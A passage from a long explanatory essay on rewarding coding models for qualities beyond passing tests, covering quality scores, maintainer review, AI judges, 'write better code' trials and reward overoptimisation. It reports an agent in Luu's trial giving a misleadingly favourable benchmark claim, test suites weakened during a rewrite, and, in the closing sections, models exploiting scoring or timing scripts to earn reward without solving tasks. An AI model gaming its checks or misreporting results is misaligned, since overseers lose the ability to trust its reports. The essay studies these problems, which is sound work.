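Skill at judging correctness doesn't carry over well to judging readability. A Themis model with 8 billion parameters scored 86.1 per cent on readability and maintainability when trained on all the pairs, but 62.3 per cent when trained on the correctness pairs alone.

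These figures measure agreement with what programmers did. Nobody checked whether the preferred version made the next change easier. Each change from GitHub affected only one file, so the pairs contain little about how a large system fits together. The main experiments test Themis only as a judge. If it were used to train a coding model, that model might learn to write programs that Themis scores too highly. When Paul and colleagues used pairs altered to mislead a judge, the largest model was still right 81 to 83 per cent of the time, but the smallest was right only about half the time. For repairing bugs in real projects, Masud and colleagues recommend using preferences only to supplement test results.

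### Training on a quality score

A static quality score needs no judges once someone has written the rules. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, built a tool that looks for flaws in Python code, such as unused functions, overly complicated ones, missing documentation and weak encryption. Each flaw has a weight between 0.5 and 10, depending on severity. The quality score is 1 / (1 + *W*), where *W* is the sum of the weights of the flaws found. The reward was 0.2 for correct formatting, plus 0.3 times the share of tests passed, plus 0.5 times the quality score.

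They trained three small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on 200 problems using the quality score, and compared them with versions trained without it. To test whether the score reflected anything people cared about, they showed experts pairs of programs from the two versions of a Qwen model, without saying which was which. The experts preferred the program from the quality-trained version in 78.6 per cent of 159 comparisons, which is a gap of 1.3 by the logistic formula.

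This is good evidence that a crude score can improve how short programs look to an expert. In the paper's example, the quality-trained model's program omits an unused import, declares its types and handles an empty list at the start. The experts chose between programs without having to modify them, so the result is weaker evidence about maintenance.

The effect on correctness was mixed. The quality-trained Qwen model passed a larger share of tests than its counterpart, and the Llama model passed about the same share. But OLMo, the smallest model, passed 21.7 per cent, compared with 30.5 per cent for its counterpart, although the paper concludes that there was no loss of correctness. Part of the reason may be that the reward does not require a program to be correct. A program that looks flawless but fails every test gets 0.70, while one that passes every test but has one medium-severity flaw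 gets 0.64.

*Beyond Pass@k* comes closer to real work by measuring what reviewers do with the code. Its score combines readability, style and ease of review. Reviewers spent 28 per cent less time on code optimised for this score, and the share of defects they found rose by 15 percentage points.

At least one company, Cosine, says it already trains this way. *Training Against Slop* (2026) describes RL that penalises duplicated logic, needless complexity, dead code and departures from a project's conventions. The grading takes the surrounding project into account, since a function can look perfect and still duplicate one elsewhere. Cosine reports that the resulting model scored 5.6 points higher on a benchmark called Slop-Bench than the model it was built from, but the company is evaluating its own product.

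### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

Project maintainers would reject many changes that pass the tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 changes written by AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Unlike human contributors, they could not revise their work after a review, so METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what they can do.

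One thing that makes agents' changes harder to review is their length. Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Position*, found that successful changes by leading models on SWE-bench Verified were consistently longer than the developers' own. Training on tests may contribute to this, because a missing check can cost the model its whole reward while an unnecessary one costs nothing. The result might look like this version of `incr_list`:

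```
def incr_list(l):
    if l is None or len(l) == 0:
        return []
    result = []
    for i in range(len(l)):
        if i < len(l):
            result.append(l[i] + 1)
    return result
```

The version with extra checks passes the same tests as the one-line version, but a reader has to work out why each check is there. The first check can also hide a bug. If another part of the program passes `None` by mistake, the one-line version stops with an error at once, while the other returns an empty list and the mistake shows up somewhere else.

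*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) presents a benchmark meant to include the maintainer's view. It comes from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the maintainer listed the requirements a change must meet to be merged and the qualities they would merely prefer. A change that fails any requirement scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets. Tests and scripts check some of these criteria, and a language model judges others, such as readability.

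Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the time, scored 51.8 per cent on all 150 tasks and 13.4 per cent on the 50 hardest. One task was to add a helper function for printing warnings throughout a project. When a warning ran over several lines, Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the helper for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The program behaves correctly, but if somebody later changes the helper to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each will go there. No test of the current behaviour could catch this, and the maintainer had made bypassing the helper a reason to reject the change.

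These criteria would make a much better reward than tests alone, if there were enough of them. At 40 hours per task, writing them for 10,000 training tasks would take 400,000 hours, or about 200 person-years from people already in short supply. Models could write the criteria, but then the reward would depend on the model's prediction of what a maintainer wants.

### Whether the next change gets harder

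A maintainer's decision is still a prediction, and the direct test is to have someone change the code later. *Echoes of AI* (2025) did this in a preregistered controlled experiment, where developers without AI help extended code that others had written with or without an AI assistant. There was no clear evidence that the AI-assisted code was easier to extend, and any gain in speed was small and statistically unreliable. However, people wrote the code in that experiment, some with assistants, whereas today's agents often write whole features.

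*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when agents keep building on their own work. It contains 36 projects that grow in three to eight steps. The agent can't see later steps in advance, and it starts each step with only the code it has written so far. One project begins as a tool for searching Python files. The next step adds JavaScript and C++, and later ones add searches by code structure, automatic fixes and three more languages. An agent whose early code assumes throughout that the files are in Python will have a lot to rewrite.

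Orlanski and colleagues measured "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with more than ten independent paths. They calculate each function's complexity by multiplying its number of paths by the square root of its length in lines. For example, if a program has one function with 16 paths and 100 lines, which scores 160, and ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines, which score 20 each, its erosion is 160/360, or 0.44. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 human-written projects. It rose over time in 77 per cent of the agents' runs and 53 per cent of the human projects. In one project, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240.

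No agent completed any project with every test passing at every step. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all tests at 14.8 per cent of the steps. Another experiment in the same paper gives reason to doubt that messy code caused these failures. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 which bad habits to avoid, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, but the share of fully correct steps also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent. If low erosion made code much easier to extend, that share should have risen.

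In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of messy code from that of bugs. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later change twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from their own. Across five coding systems and two models, the agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own code. If all earlier tests also had to keep passing, their success rate fell from 33.6 to 19.6 per cent.

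Most of this came from bugs. In 68 per cent of cases, the agent's own code already failed some of the earlier tests, and agents almost never fixed those failures. When the code passed all the earlier tests, agents succeeded 56.6 per cent of the time building on their own code and 54.3 per cent building on the developers' code, a difference that could be due to chance. The size and complexity of an agent's earlier change also didn't predict whether it would make the next task fail, although there were only 36 such failures to analyse.

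This weakens the case for static quality scores, at least when the next programmer is an agent. It doesn't show that design is unimportant, because the sequences had only three steps, the developers' median change was 17 lines, and half of the projects had fewer than 1,800 lines. A tax rate repeated in forty places would cause little trouble at that scale. An agent can also read in seconds a 240-line function that may take a person an afternoon.

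### Whether a judge can reward work better than its own

Training a model to surpass the best human programmers requires a judge to prefer programs that the judge could not have written. This is often possible, because recognising a good result can be much easier than producing one. Anna may not know how to design an invoice page, but she can tell which of two pages lets her finish sooner, so her design skill doesn't limit the reward.

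The judge doesn't have to be very reliable either. Suppose a model occasionally produces a kind of design better than any in use. If judges prefer it 60 per cent of the time, the logistic formula gives it an advantage of 0.41, and training will make it more common. If they can't tell the difference, the advantage is zero. If they prefer it only 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because it looks unfamiliar, the advantage is −0.41 and training will make it rarer. Adding more judges can average out random mistakes, but it won't correct for a dislike that most of them share.

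People can judge an interface by using it, but to judge an architecture they have to guess which changes will come. A reviewer who doesn't expect the tax rate to change has no reason to object to the forty copies, and one who expects the company to switch databases may demand an extra layer of code that nobody ever needs. Excellent architects can disagree about which changes to expect, and it may take years to find out who was right.

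Seeing what is wrong with a program's structure may be harder for agents than fixing it. *CodeTaste* (2026) tested agents on refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. They scored up to 70 per cent on its measure of alignment when given detailed instructions, but less than 8 per cent when they had to work out for themselves what needed restructuring.

Critiques can help judges. In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had just found it, which gave the researchers examples with known answers. For mistakes that models had made on their own, people preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63 per cent of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone and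 found about as many real ones.

Later reward models often write out their reasoning before they give a score, but this hasn't solved the problem. Paul and colleagues tested several and found that they made poor use of the extra computation and gave scores too coarse to distinguish similar programs. One 14-billion-parameter model picked the more readable program only 25 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, probably because ties counted as mistakes.

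A critique is most useful when someone can check it. If a critic claims that a program crashes on an empty list, a judge can run the program on one and see. There is no such test for a claim that the program will be hard to extend, so a persuasive critic could make judges less accurate.

Another approach relies on the stronger model to see past its judge's mistakes. OpenAI researchers tested this weak-to-strong training in 2023 by using a small model's answers as training labels for a larger one. The small model stood in for people supervising a system more capable than they are. The larger model often did better than its teacher, presumably because it already knew something about the task and didn't copy every error. The researchers measured how much of the gap it closed:

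(student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the student reaches 75 per cent when trained on the teacher's labels and 90 per cent when trained on correct ones, the teacher's labels have closed half of the gap between 60 and 90. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model the size of GPT-2 reached about the level of GPT-3.5. But on predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, simple training closed only about 10 per cent of the gap. Judging usability and maintainability is closer to predicting those preferences. The models are old, and nobody has shown that the same figures apply to software design, but the result is a reason not to rely on a strong model to correct a weak judge's mistakes.

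Rewarding programs that a weaker judge can understand may work better. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model could check, and people found these solutions easier to check as well. Training only for correct answers made solutions harder to check. For software, a trainer could ask a smaller model to change the finished program and reward the model that wrote it if the change works, so nobody would have to judge the architecture.

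### Making a model live with its own code

The same idea leads to training on long projects, in which the model would write the first version of a program and then make a series of changes without knowing in advance what they will be. Its reward would be the number of steps at which the new feature works and all the old ones still do. A model that wrote the tax rate into forty places would lose reward at the step that changes the rate, even if nobody had recognised the bad design beforehand. Because the reward depends on whether later changes work rather than on a human's idea of good architecture, it could in principle favour designs better than any that people use.

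The results of Pan and colleagues suggest that this reward would first teach models not to leave bugs behind. That would be valuable, since ordinary training on separate tasks gives models less incentive to learn it. Whether models would also learn good design depends on how long the projects are and what changes they include. If most projects eventually require another programming language, the model will learn to prepare for that change, even in programs that will never need it. Real project histories contain realistic changes, but a model may have seen those histories in pretraining and know what comes next.

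The reward would also favour code that suits the model. If the same model always makes the next change, it may settle on enormous functions or private conventions that it handles well but people can't follow. A trainer could reduce this risk by having different models, and occasionally people, take over at different steps. How much the risk matters depends on who will maintain the software. *Echoes of AI* argues that people must remain able to change code by hand for the foreseeable future, but a company that leaves all changes to agents may care less about whether people can follow the code.

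The computation is affordable for fairly short projects. One project in *SlopCodeBench* cost about $8 and took about half an hour with GPT-5.5, so 40,000 attempts would cost around $330,000.

*SWE-MILE* (2026) notes that even within a single long task, it is hard to tell which decision deserved the reward. It is harder in a project with eight steps, because the mistake that ruins the last step may have been made in the first.

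A trainer could isolate the effect of one decision with Pan and colleagues' method, which takes several working versions of the first step, has agents attempt the same later changes on each, and compares the results. But an agent's success depends heavily on chance. If the success rate is around 55 per cent and two versions differ by 5.6 percentage points, the trainer would need about 630 independent runs per version for the difference to be twice its standard error. Large differences between designs would take far fewer runs to detect, so this method could teach a model to avoid terrible architecture long before it could teach subtler design choices.

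A simulated project can also present eight changes in half an hour, but someone has to invent them, while real changes come from new laws, new customers and new hardware. A trainer could instead wait two years to see how a design holds up in real use, but by then several newer models will probably have replaced the one that wrote it.

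## The general instruction to make a program better

Every reward discussed so far requires someone to decide what to measure. An instruction like "Make this faster, safer and easier to use" leaves that decision to the model. If models could work out good measurements, one such instruction might replace all the separate rewards.

### Asking for better code

Max Woolf (2025), a data scientist, ran the "write better code" trial that Willison described. He asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a Python program that takes a million random whole numbers between 1 and 100,000, finds those whose digits add up to 30, and returns the difference between the largest and the smallest of them. He then replied "write better code" four times. In a second conversation he spelled out what he wanted, including efficient algorithms, parallel processing and no unnecessary code, and threatened the model with a $100 fine.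 The table gives each program's speed relative to the first one, which took 657 milliseconds.

| Program | With "write better code" | With detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 1 | 59 |
| Revision 1 | 2.7 | 9.1 (wrong digit sums) |
| Revision 2 | 5.1 | 65 (wrong digit sums) |
| Revision 3 | 4.1 | 100 (wrong digit sums) |
| Revision 4 | about 100 | 95 |

The vague request eventually made the program about 100 times as fast, but it also added performance logging, code for handling a forced shutdown and a decorated table of results, none of which Woolf wanted.

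The detailed instructions led to fast code sooner, and to much less code. But three of the four revisions added up hexadecimal digits instead of decimal ones. For 48, which is 30 in hexadecimal, they got 3 instead of 12. For almost any list of this kind, the right answer is 95,931 and hexadecimal digits give 99,735, so comparing the answer with the first program's would have exposed the mistake. Woolf's instructions described speed at length but included no check on the result.

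He tried one task with one model, and had to repair some of the programs before they would run. So the trial shows what can go wrong with each kind of instruction, but not how often.

### A number to beat

Woolf (2026), in *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*, tried the idea again with agents that could run benchmarks. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write UMAP in Rust, a fast programming language. UMAP is an algorithm that compresses data with hundreds of columns into a few so that people can plot it. Woolf told the agent to keep optimising until the code was as "fast as it can be". The agent adjusted a few settings, gained little speed and stopped.

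Woolf next told the agent to run the benchmarks before changing anything, then make every one at least 1.2 times as fast as that baseline. He also told it not to alter the benchmarks and to continue until it ran out of ideas. This time the agent reached the target and kept going. He reports that this approach, used with newer models, gave total speed-ups of between 2 and 20 times, depending on the program.

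The target probably helped because the agent could tell when it hadn't finished. But the two prompts differed in several ways, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the number, and the second prompt still asked for code "as fast as possible". In a later version, posted on Hacker News under his username minimaxir, Woolf added a paragraph encouraging the agent to invent completely new algorithms. He found that this led to further gains in projects that had stopped improving. General encouragement can evidently help when there is also a measurement.

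In a February post, Woolf (2026) compared the agents' Rust programs with established libraries. Each figure is the new program's speed divided by the library's.

| Algorithm | Against a Rust library | Against a Python library |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP | 2–10 | 9–30 |
| HDBSCAN, which groups similar data points | 23–100 | 3–10 |
| Gradient-boosted trees, a prediction method | 1.1–1.5 | 24–42 in training, 1–5 in prediction |

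These would be large improvements on mature software, but Woolf measured them himself on his own laptop. When one of the Rust libraries beat his version by a factor of four, he told Opus 4.6 to win every benchmark against it, and it did. The final comparison therefore used benchmarks that the agent had already optimised for. Woolf isn't an expert in Rust and can't vouch for the quality of the code. Another of his programs, which searches for similar items in a list, beat the widely used numpy library on a Mac but lost to it on Windows and Linux.

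Companies report similar experiences. In August 2026, Anthropic's engineers used Claude to make the claude.ai website and desktop app about three times as fast in two weeks. According to Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026), Claude worked best when it had a number to improve. Run time varied too much between measurements, so Claude counted processor instructions instead. In one frequently used piece of code, cutting the instruction count by 48 per cent reduced run time by 78 per cent. An automatic check rejected any later change that raised the count.

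In *Auto-Optim*, Somov (2026) at the video company HeyGen gave Claude Code a benchmark, a quality check that it couldn't tamper with and one file of rules. Claude Code then made a video decoder three times as fast in 18 experiments, without further help. An earlier attempt, in which people steered the work, took 105 experiments to reach the same speed-up. The people who set up the later attempt already knew that a threefold gain was possible, which probably helped them choose a good benchmark and quality check.

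General prohibitions seem to have the same weakness as general goals. In Luu's *The benchmarkpocalypse*, an agent spent a month building a program for searching text by pattern, with instructions not to tailor it to the benchmark. The agent reported that its program was 1.4 times as fast as the standard Rust library. On other benchmarks the program was ten times slower, apart from some cases that took too long to finish. Luu then told the agent that a separate, hidden set of benchmarks would decide its score, and the program improved until it was 2.4 times slower than the library. He warns that his figures are rough, and he later found that the agent had run the original benchmark incorrectly. Still, telling the agent how he would check its work helped more than telling it not to tailor the program to the benchmark.

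### What the instruction leaves out

"Better" depends on who will use the program. The logging system in Woolf's first trial was useless for a small puzzle, but a company that runs a service day and night might have asked for it. Unless someone tells the model which case applies, it has to guess.

Which program is better also depends on what it will be used for. If Woolf's digit program will only get random lists, the fastest version prints 95,931 without reading the list and is right about 99.99 per cent of the time, but that version is worthless if users supply their own lists. For UMAP, Woolf asked for benchmarks with up to 100,000 rows and 768 columns, because a change that helps with small datasets may not help with large ones.

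The instruction also leaves out what must stay the same. *Improving React page performance with AI agents*, from the company Metaview, describes how an engineer there tried to make a page that streams AI-generated messages run more smoothly on slow computers. He had Claude Opus 4.5 build a benchmark that replayed a real session at triple speed on an artificially slowed processor. After several changes, the 95th percentile of the time needed to draw each frame fell by about 76 per cent. Removing the animations that shifted messages around the page was one of the most effective changes, and it cut the average frame time by 27 per cent. But Metaview had worked on smooth transitions so that users wouldn't get lost among the messages, and frame times don't measure whether users now get lost more often.

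Finally, someone has to decide when to stop improving the program. Opus 4.5 stopped too soon when Woolf asked for the fastest possible code. An agent can also go on too long, since each further gain uses computation and may make the code harder to read. Woolf noted that readability suffered considerably when he asked for optimised code in his 2025 trial.

A more capable model can fill some of these gaps by guessing well. In *What happened in december 2025 or how I got a 40x speedup?*, mliezun (2026) gave successive models the same prompt over 15 months, asking them to speed up the interpreter for a small programming language. The gains were small with the earlier models, but with those of late 2025 the interpreter became 40 times as fast. The prompt hadn't changed, so the improvement came from the models or the tools around them.

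An interpreter is a favourable case for the general instruction to make a program better, because it's fairly obvious that existing programs should still give the same results. For an invoice service, the choice between favouring customers with ten invoices and those with ten thousand depends on the company's business. If nothing in the code indicates the answer, a larger model can't work it out and would have to ask.

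### Three qualities and one score

Suppose the measurements already exist, and three versions of the invoice service get these scores out of 10. The last three columns show the total scores under different weights.

| Program | Speed | Security | Usability | Equal weights | Speed counts double | Usability counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 19 | **28** | 25 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 6 | **20** | 26 | 26 |
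| C | 5 | 5 | 9 | 19 | 24 | **28** |

Each program is the best under one set of weights for speed, safety and ease of use. The instruction to improve the service on all three doesn't specify the weights, so it can't determine which program is best.

In training, the weights given to qualities like speed and usability determine what the model learns. If these three programs formed a GRPO group and speed counted double, A's advantage would be +1.22, B's 0 and C's −1.22. If usability counted double, A's would be −1.07, B's −0.27 and C's +1.34. The model would learn to write programs like C less often with the first weighting and more often with the second, although the programs and their scores are the same.

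The weights a trainer sets may also differ from the ones that take effect. Under GRPO, a quality affects training only to the extent that the attempts in a group differ in it. If speed scores range from 2 to 9 and security scores only from 7 to 8, speed will decide most comparisons even with equal weights. Masud and colleagues list scaling, sensitivity to weights and conflicts between goals among the problems with combined rewards.

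A weighted sum also allows a strength in one quality to make up for a weakness in another. With equal weights, a gain of two points in speed offsets a loss of two points in security, which may be acceptable if security falls from 10 to 8 but not if it falls from 3 to 1. A model trained on such a sum will improve whichever quality raises the score most easily, which is often speed because a timer can measure it immediately.

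A gate sets a minimum for one quality before another can count. Suppose the fastest version that meets a minimum security score wins. If the minimum is 5, A fails and B wins, but if it is 4, A wins. With a gate, nobody has to decide how many points of speed a point of security is worth, but someone still has to set the minimum. The gate also doesn't reward the model for exceeding the minimum, since a program with a security score of 5 earns the same as an equally fast one with a score of 10.

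Masud and colleagues recommend a correctness gate for most tasks where the code can run. One method they describe, Posterior-GRPO, also rewards good reasoning, but only if the program passes its tests, so persuasive reasoning can't compensate for a program that fails.

A gate that allows a small loss in each run can allow a large one over many runs. Woolf's later prompt lets the agent give up as much as 5 per cent of a program's accuracy for speed, measured against a baseline taken at the start of each run. If ten runs each just reached the target speedup of 1.2 times and used the full allowance, the program would be 6.2 times as fast but keep 60 per cent of its original accuracy. Measuring every run against the first baseline would limit the total loss to 5 per cent.

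A third rule, which needs no weights, is to accept only Pareto improvements, changes that make a program better in at least one quality and worse in none. Suppose the current version of the service scores 5 for speed, 4 for security and 6 for usability. All three programs are Pareto improvements on it, so the rule allows any of them. But none is a Pareto improvement on another, so the rule gives no way to choose between them. If the company adopts A, the rule then prevents it from moving to C, because C is slower.

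Rewarding Pareto improvements would teach a model to look for changes without a downside, such as removing unnecessary work. This is a sensible reading of the general instruction, and most users would be happy with the results. But it would discourage worthwhile tradeoffs. For example, a strict Pareto rule would reject checking a customer's identity before showing an invoice if the check added a millisecond.

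The rule is harder to satisfy when there are more qualities. If a change that improves one quality has an 80 per cent chance of leaving each other quality unharmed, and these chances are independent, it passes 64 per cent of the time with two other qualities and 13 per cent with nine. Measurement noise also makes the rule reject harmless changes unless the trainer allows small losses, and those can accumulate, as they do with Woolf's gate.

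There is little evidence yet on how well models handle such trade-offs. Sehgal, Hou and colleagues (2026) note in *FORMULACODE* that existing code benchmarks mostly use pass-or-fail results or a single objective. Their benchmark has 957 performance problems from large real projects and measures several aspects of performance, but someone still has to decide how much each aspect matters.

### Models that write their own checks

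In a more ambitious version of the proposal, the model would first turn the instruction into tests, benchmarks and a rubric (a list of criteria with points for each), then improve the program until it did well on all of them. For "easier to use", the criteria might be that a customer can reach any invoice in three clicks, that every error message explains what to do next, and that the page works on a phone. A script could check some of these, and a language model could judge the others.

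With a rubric, the trainer can ask people about a small sample of programs instead of every one. If users compared 100 pairs of programs and the rubric agreed with them on 75, its estimated accuracy would be 75%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The same rubric could then score 40,000 attempts. The trainer would have to repeat the comparison as training changed the programs, because a rubric that distinguishes clumsy programs from decent ones may not distinguish decent programs from excellent ones.

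There is still little evidence that rubrics make good rewards for software. Robeyns and Aitchison's quality score and Cosine's penalties for needless code both resemble rubrics, but neither shows that a model can write a good rubric from a general instruction.

There is better evidence that models can learn to write their own tests. In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to work in rounds. In each round, the model writes a program and tests for it, runs the tests and uses the results to revise the program.

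If a model were rewarded only for the share of its own tests that its program passed, it could earn the full reward by writing tests that any program would pass. Jin and colleagues prevented this by using a reference solution for every training problem. Part of the reward for writing tests is the share of them that the reference solution passes, so wrong tests lower the reward. The other part is the improvement in the next version of the program, measured on the problem's existing tests.

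Suppose the first program passes 40 per cent of the existing tests. The model then writes ten tests of its own, eight of them valid, and its revised program passes 70 per cent of the existing tests. The test-writing step gets a reward of 0.8 for the valid tests and 0.3 for the improvement, or 1.1 in total. Ten valid but trivial tests would get 1.0 and probably lead to no improvement, so useful tests can get a higher reward even if a few are wrong. A separate reward depends on the final program.

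On LiveCodeBench, the trained model solved 34.8 per cent of the problems with its first program and 38.7 per cent after 25 rounds, although it had trained with only three. It had no reference solutions or ready-made tests during the evaluation. Ordinary RL on the same starting model reached 32.8 per cent. Revision did not break any correct programs. When Jin and colleagues rewarded only the final result and allowed eight rounds, the model broke 1.32 per cent of its correct programs.

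The model also solved more problems than its starting model when both got up to 128 attempts, a gain that ordinary RL did not produce. This result is relevant to the dispute over whether RL adds skill, but each attempt could include ten rounds of testing and revision and so used more computation.

So a model can learn to check its own work and then do so without help. But the model learned this on contest problems, where the problem statement defined what correct meant and someone had already written a correct solution. When the goal is to make a program "easier to use", the trainer has no reference solution to determine which of the model's tests are valid.

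Anthropic rewrote in Rust the Python core of its API, the service through which other programs use Claude. It had an unusually good reference for checking the new version, because the old one was still running. According to menow.fr's *Claude a aidé Anthropic à réécrire son API*, Claude produced a first version in about a week, but proving that it behaved like the old one took months. In April, about 98 per cent of the tests passed, but the new version matched the old one on only about a quarter of the traffic the engineers compared. The team also found more than a hundred places where the tests carried over from the old version had become less strict.

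Comparing the new code with the old service on real traffic exposed errors that the tests had missed, because nobody had adapted the traffic to suit the new code. Without an old service to compare with, weak tests could go unnoticed for longer.

People therefore still have to use their judgment when models write the checks, but at a different stage. In the claude.ai project, Claude built benchmarks, found the causes of delays and wrote the fixes, but engineers set the goals, made the difficult choices and approved each of the more than 3,000 changes. They also released the riskiest changes to employees first. Metaview's engineer had to decide that smoothness on slow computers mattered and that a replayed session was a fair way to measure it. Such decisions determine what "better" means, but they take far less time than writing the code, and one good benchmark can serve for thousands of attempts.

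### Whether improvement carries over

The fifth premise is that training on some measurements also improves what nobody measured. The general instruction would be most valuable if this were true. A model could get better at the same quality on new tasks, or at other qualities. The evidence for the first is much stronger.

Jin and colleagues trained their model on one collection of contest problems and tested it on others. It solved 33.6 per cent of the problems in CodeContests, up from 18.5 per cent before training. Ma and colleagues' model, trained on proofs in Dafny and Python, also got better at proving Rust programs correct, and the SWE-RL model improved at mathematics after training on bug fixes. In each case, both the training tasks and the new tasks had exact answers.

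Even this kind of transfer has limits. Anthropic used to test applicants for its performance engineering team by asking them to speed up a program for a fictional chip. The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best applicants within the two-hour limit. Tristan Hume, who leads the team, then replaced the test with puzzles that allow only a few odd commands and very little memory. Claude failed these, according to Hume, because such puzzles rarely appear in its training data. Newer models may well do better, but at that point Claude's skill at optimising code depended on the code being fairly familiar.

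Transfer to other qualities looks weaker. Training for correctness did not make code fast in the Meta and Inria study, and reward models trained to score correctness were poor at scoring readability. Wang and colleagues' security training did raise a model's general programming score, but its reward also required programs to work correctly.

Some changes improve several qualities at once. Deleting unused code, for example, leaves less to read and less for an attacker to exploit. Other changes improve one quality but can harm another, as when the speed-trained models dropped structure that other software might need. Training on several qualities would reward changes that improve them together more often than training on speed alone, but it wouldn't protect a quality that the trainers had left out.

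None of these studies ran a direct test. That would mean training a model on general instructions while rewarding, say, speed, security and readability, and then measuring something that had never affected the reward, such as whether blind people can use its programs with a screen reader. If that improved too, the model would have learned something about what people mean by "better". The result would have to be compared with that of a model trained to the same level of correctness, because broken programs are hard for everyone to use.

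## When the score rises and the program does not improve

A model can learn to score well on a set of measurements without writing better software. The fourth premise is that software quality keeps rising with the score, and a trainer who sees only the score can't tell when that stops being true.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an example from legal reasoning in which the reward favoured surface features of an answer, such as length. Over about 15,000 scored answers, this reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward it stood in for stayed flat. By the end, many answers reached the token limit.

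### Noise, gaps and influence

Suppose a trainer rewards a model for writing fast sorting programs. The score may be noisy, so that the same program gets a different time on each run. It may be incomplete, because the trainer times short lists while users sort long ones. Or the model may be able to influence the score, for example by changing the timing script.

Noise mostly wastes effort. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what happens if the score is the true quality plus an independent random error that averages zero, and both follow a bell curve:

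expected quality = average + (score − average) × *V*_q / (*V*_q + *V*_n)

*V*_q is the variance of quality and *V*_n the variance of the noise. If they are equal, a program that scores 10 points above the mean is, on average, 5 points better than the mean. Averaging four measurements of each program cuts *V*_n to a quarter and raises the 5 points to 8. Choosing the highest score is therefore still worthwhile, however hard the trainer optimises. It can fail if the errors are rare but enormous. If a timer wrongly reads almost zero seconds once in a million runs, the top score among several million attempts will probably be a timing error.

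An incomplete score is a more serious problem, because training can make quality worse. This is the usual meaning of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." At first, a model trained for speed can remove wasted work, which users also want. When little wasted work remains, the easiest way to save more time may be to drop a safety check or the structure that other software needs, as some of the speed-trained models did. A more capable model runs out of harmless speedups sooner and finds more harmful ones.

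If the model can influence the score, it can get full marks without solving the task. These exploits do more damage on harder tasks, as do the wrong programs that a weak test suite passes. If the model exploits the scoring script in one attempt in 1,000 and solves the task honestly in one in 10,000, about 91 per cent of the rewarded attempts are exploits. Tasks that no human can do are likely to be this hard for the model, at least when training on them begins.

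More training also gives the model more chances to find an exploit. If one attempt in 100,000 finds one, a run of 40,000 attempts has a 33 per cent chance of including at least one exploit, and the 5.3 million attempts that R1-Zero made would include about 53. With GRPO, if one attempt in a group uses an exploit and the rest fail, that attempt gets the largest advantage possible, so a few could be enough to teach the model to use the exploit regularly.

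### The rise and fall of true quality

Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judge with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label the better answer in about 90,000 pairs, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models. Because the large reward model could score any answer, they could track true quality throughout the optimisation.

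The small reward model's score kept rising. True quality rose with it for a while, then fell.

They optimised in two ways. One was RL. The other was best-of-*n*, which means generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest score. In both cases they measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the starting model's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new answers, of log(*p*_new / *p*_old), where the two probabilities are those of the same answer after and before optimisation. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality *R* fitted these formulas:

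- Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- RL: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how fast the reward model's flaws reduce it. Quality peaks at *d* = α / 2β for best-of-*n* and at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) for RL. With invented constants α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the best-of-*n* peak is at *d* = 3.

| Answers generated (*n*) | *d* | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
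| 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 147 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0.8 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula's form after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the outcome, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Many trainers add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, but in these experiments it improved true quality no more than stopping early did.

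Gao and colleagues found evidence against the idea that more capable models exploit a score more. They compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. True quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between the reward model's score and true quality was about the same size. The larger model gained less, but it had started from a higher level. However, both models are tiny by current standards, and they could influence the reward model only through the text they wrote, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can open files and run commands.

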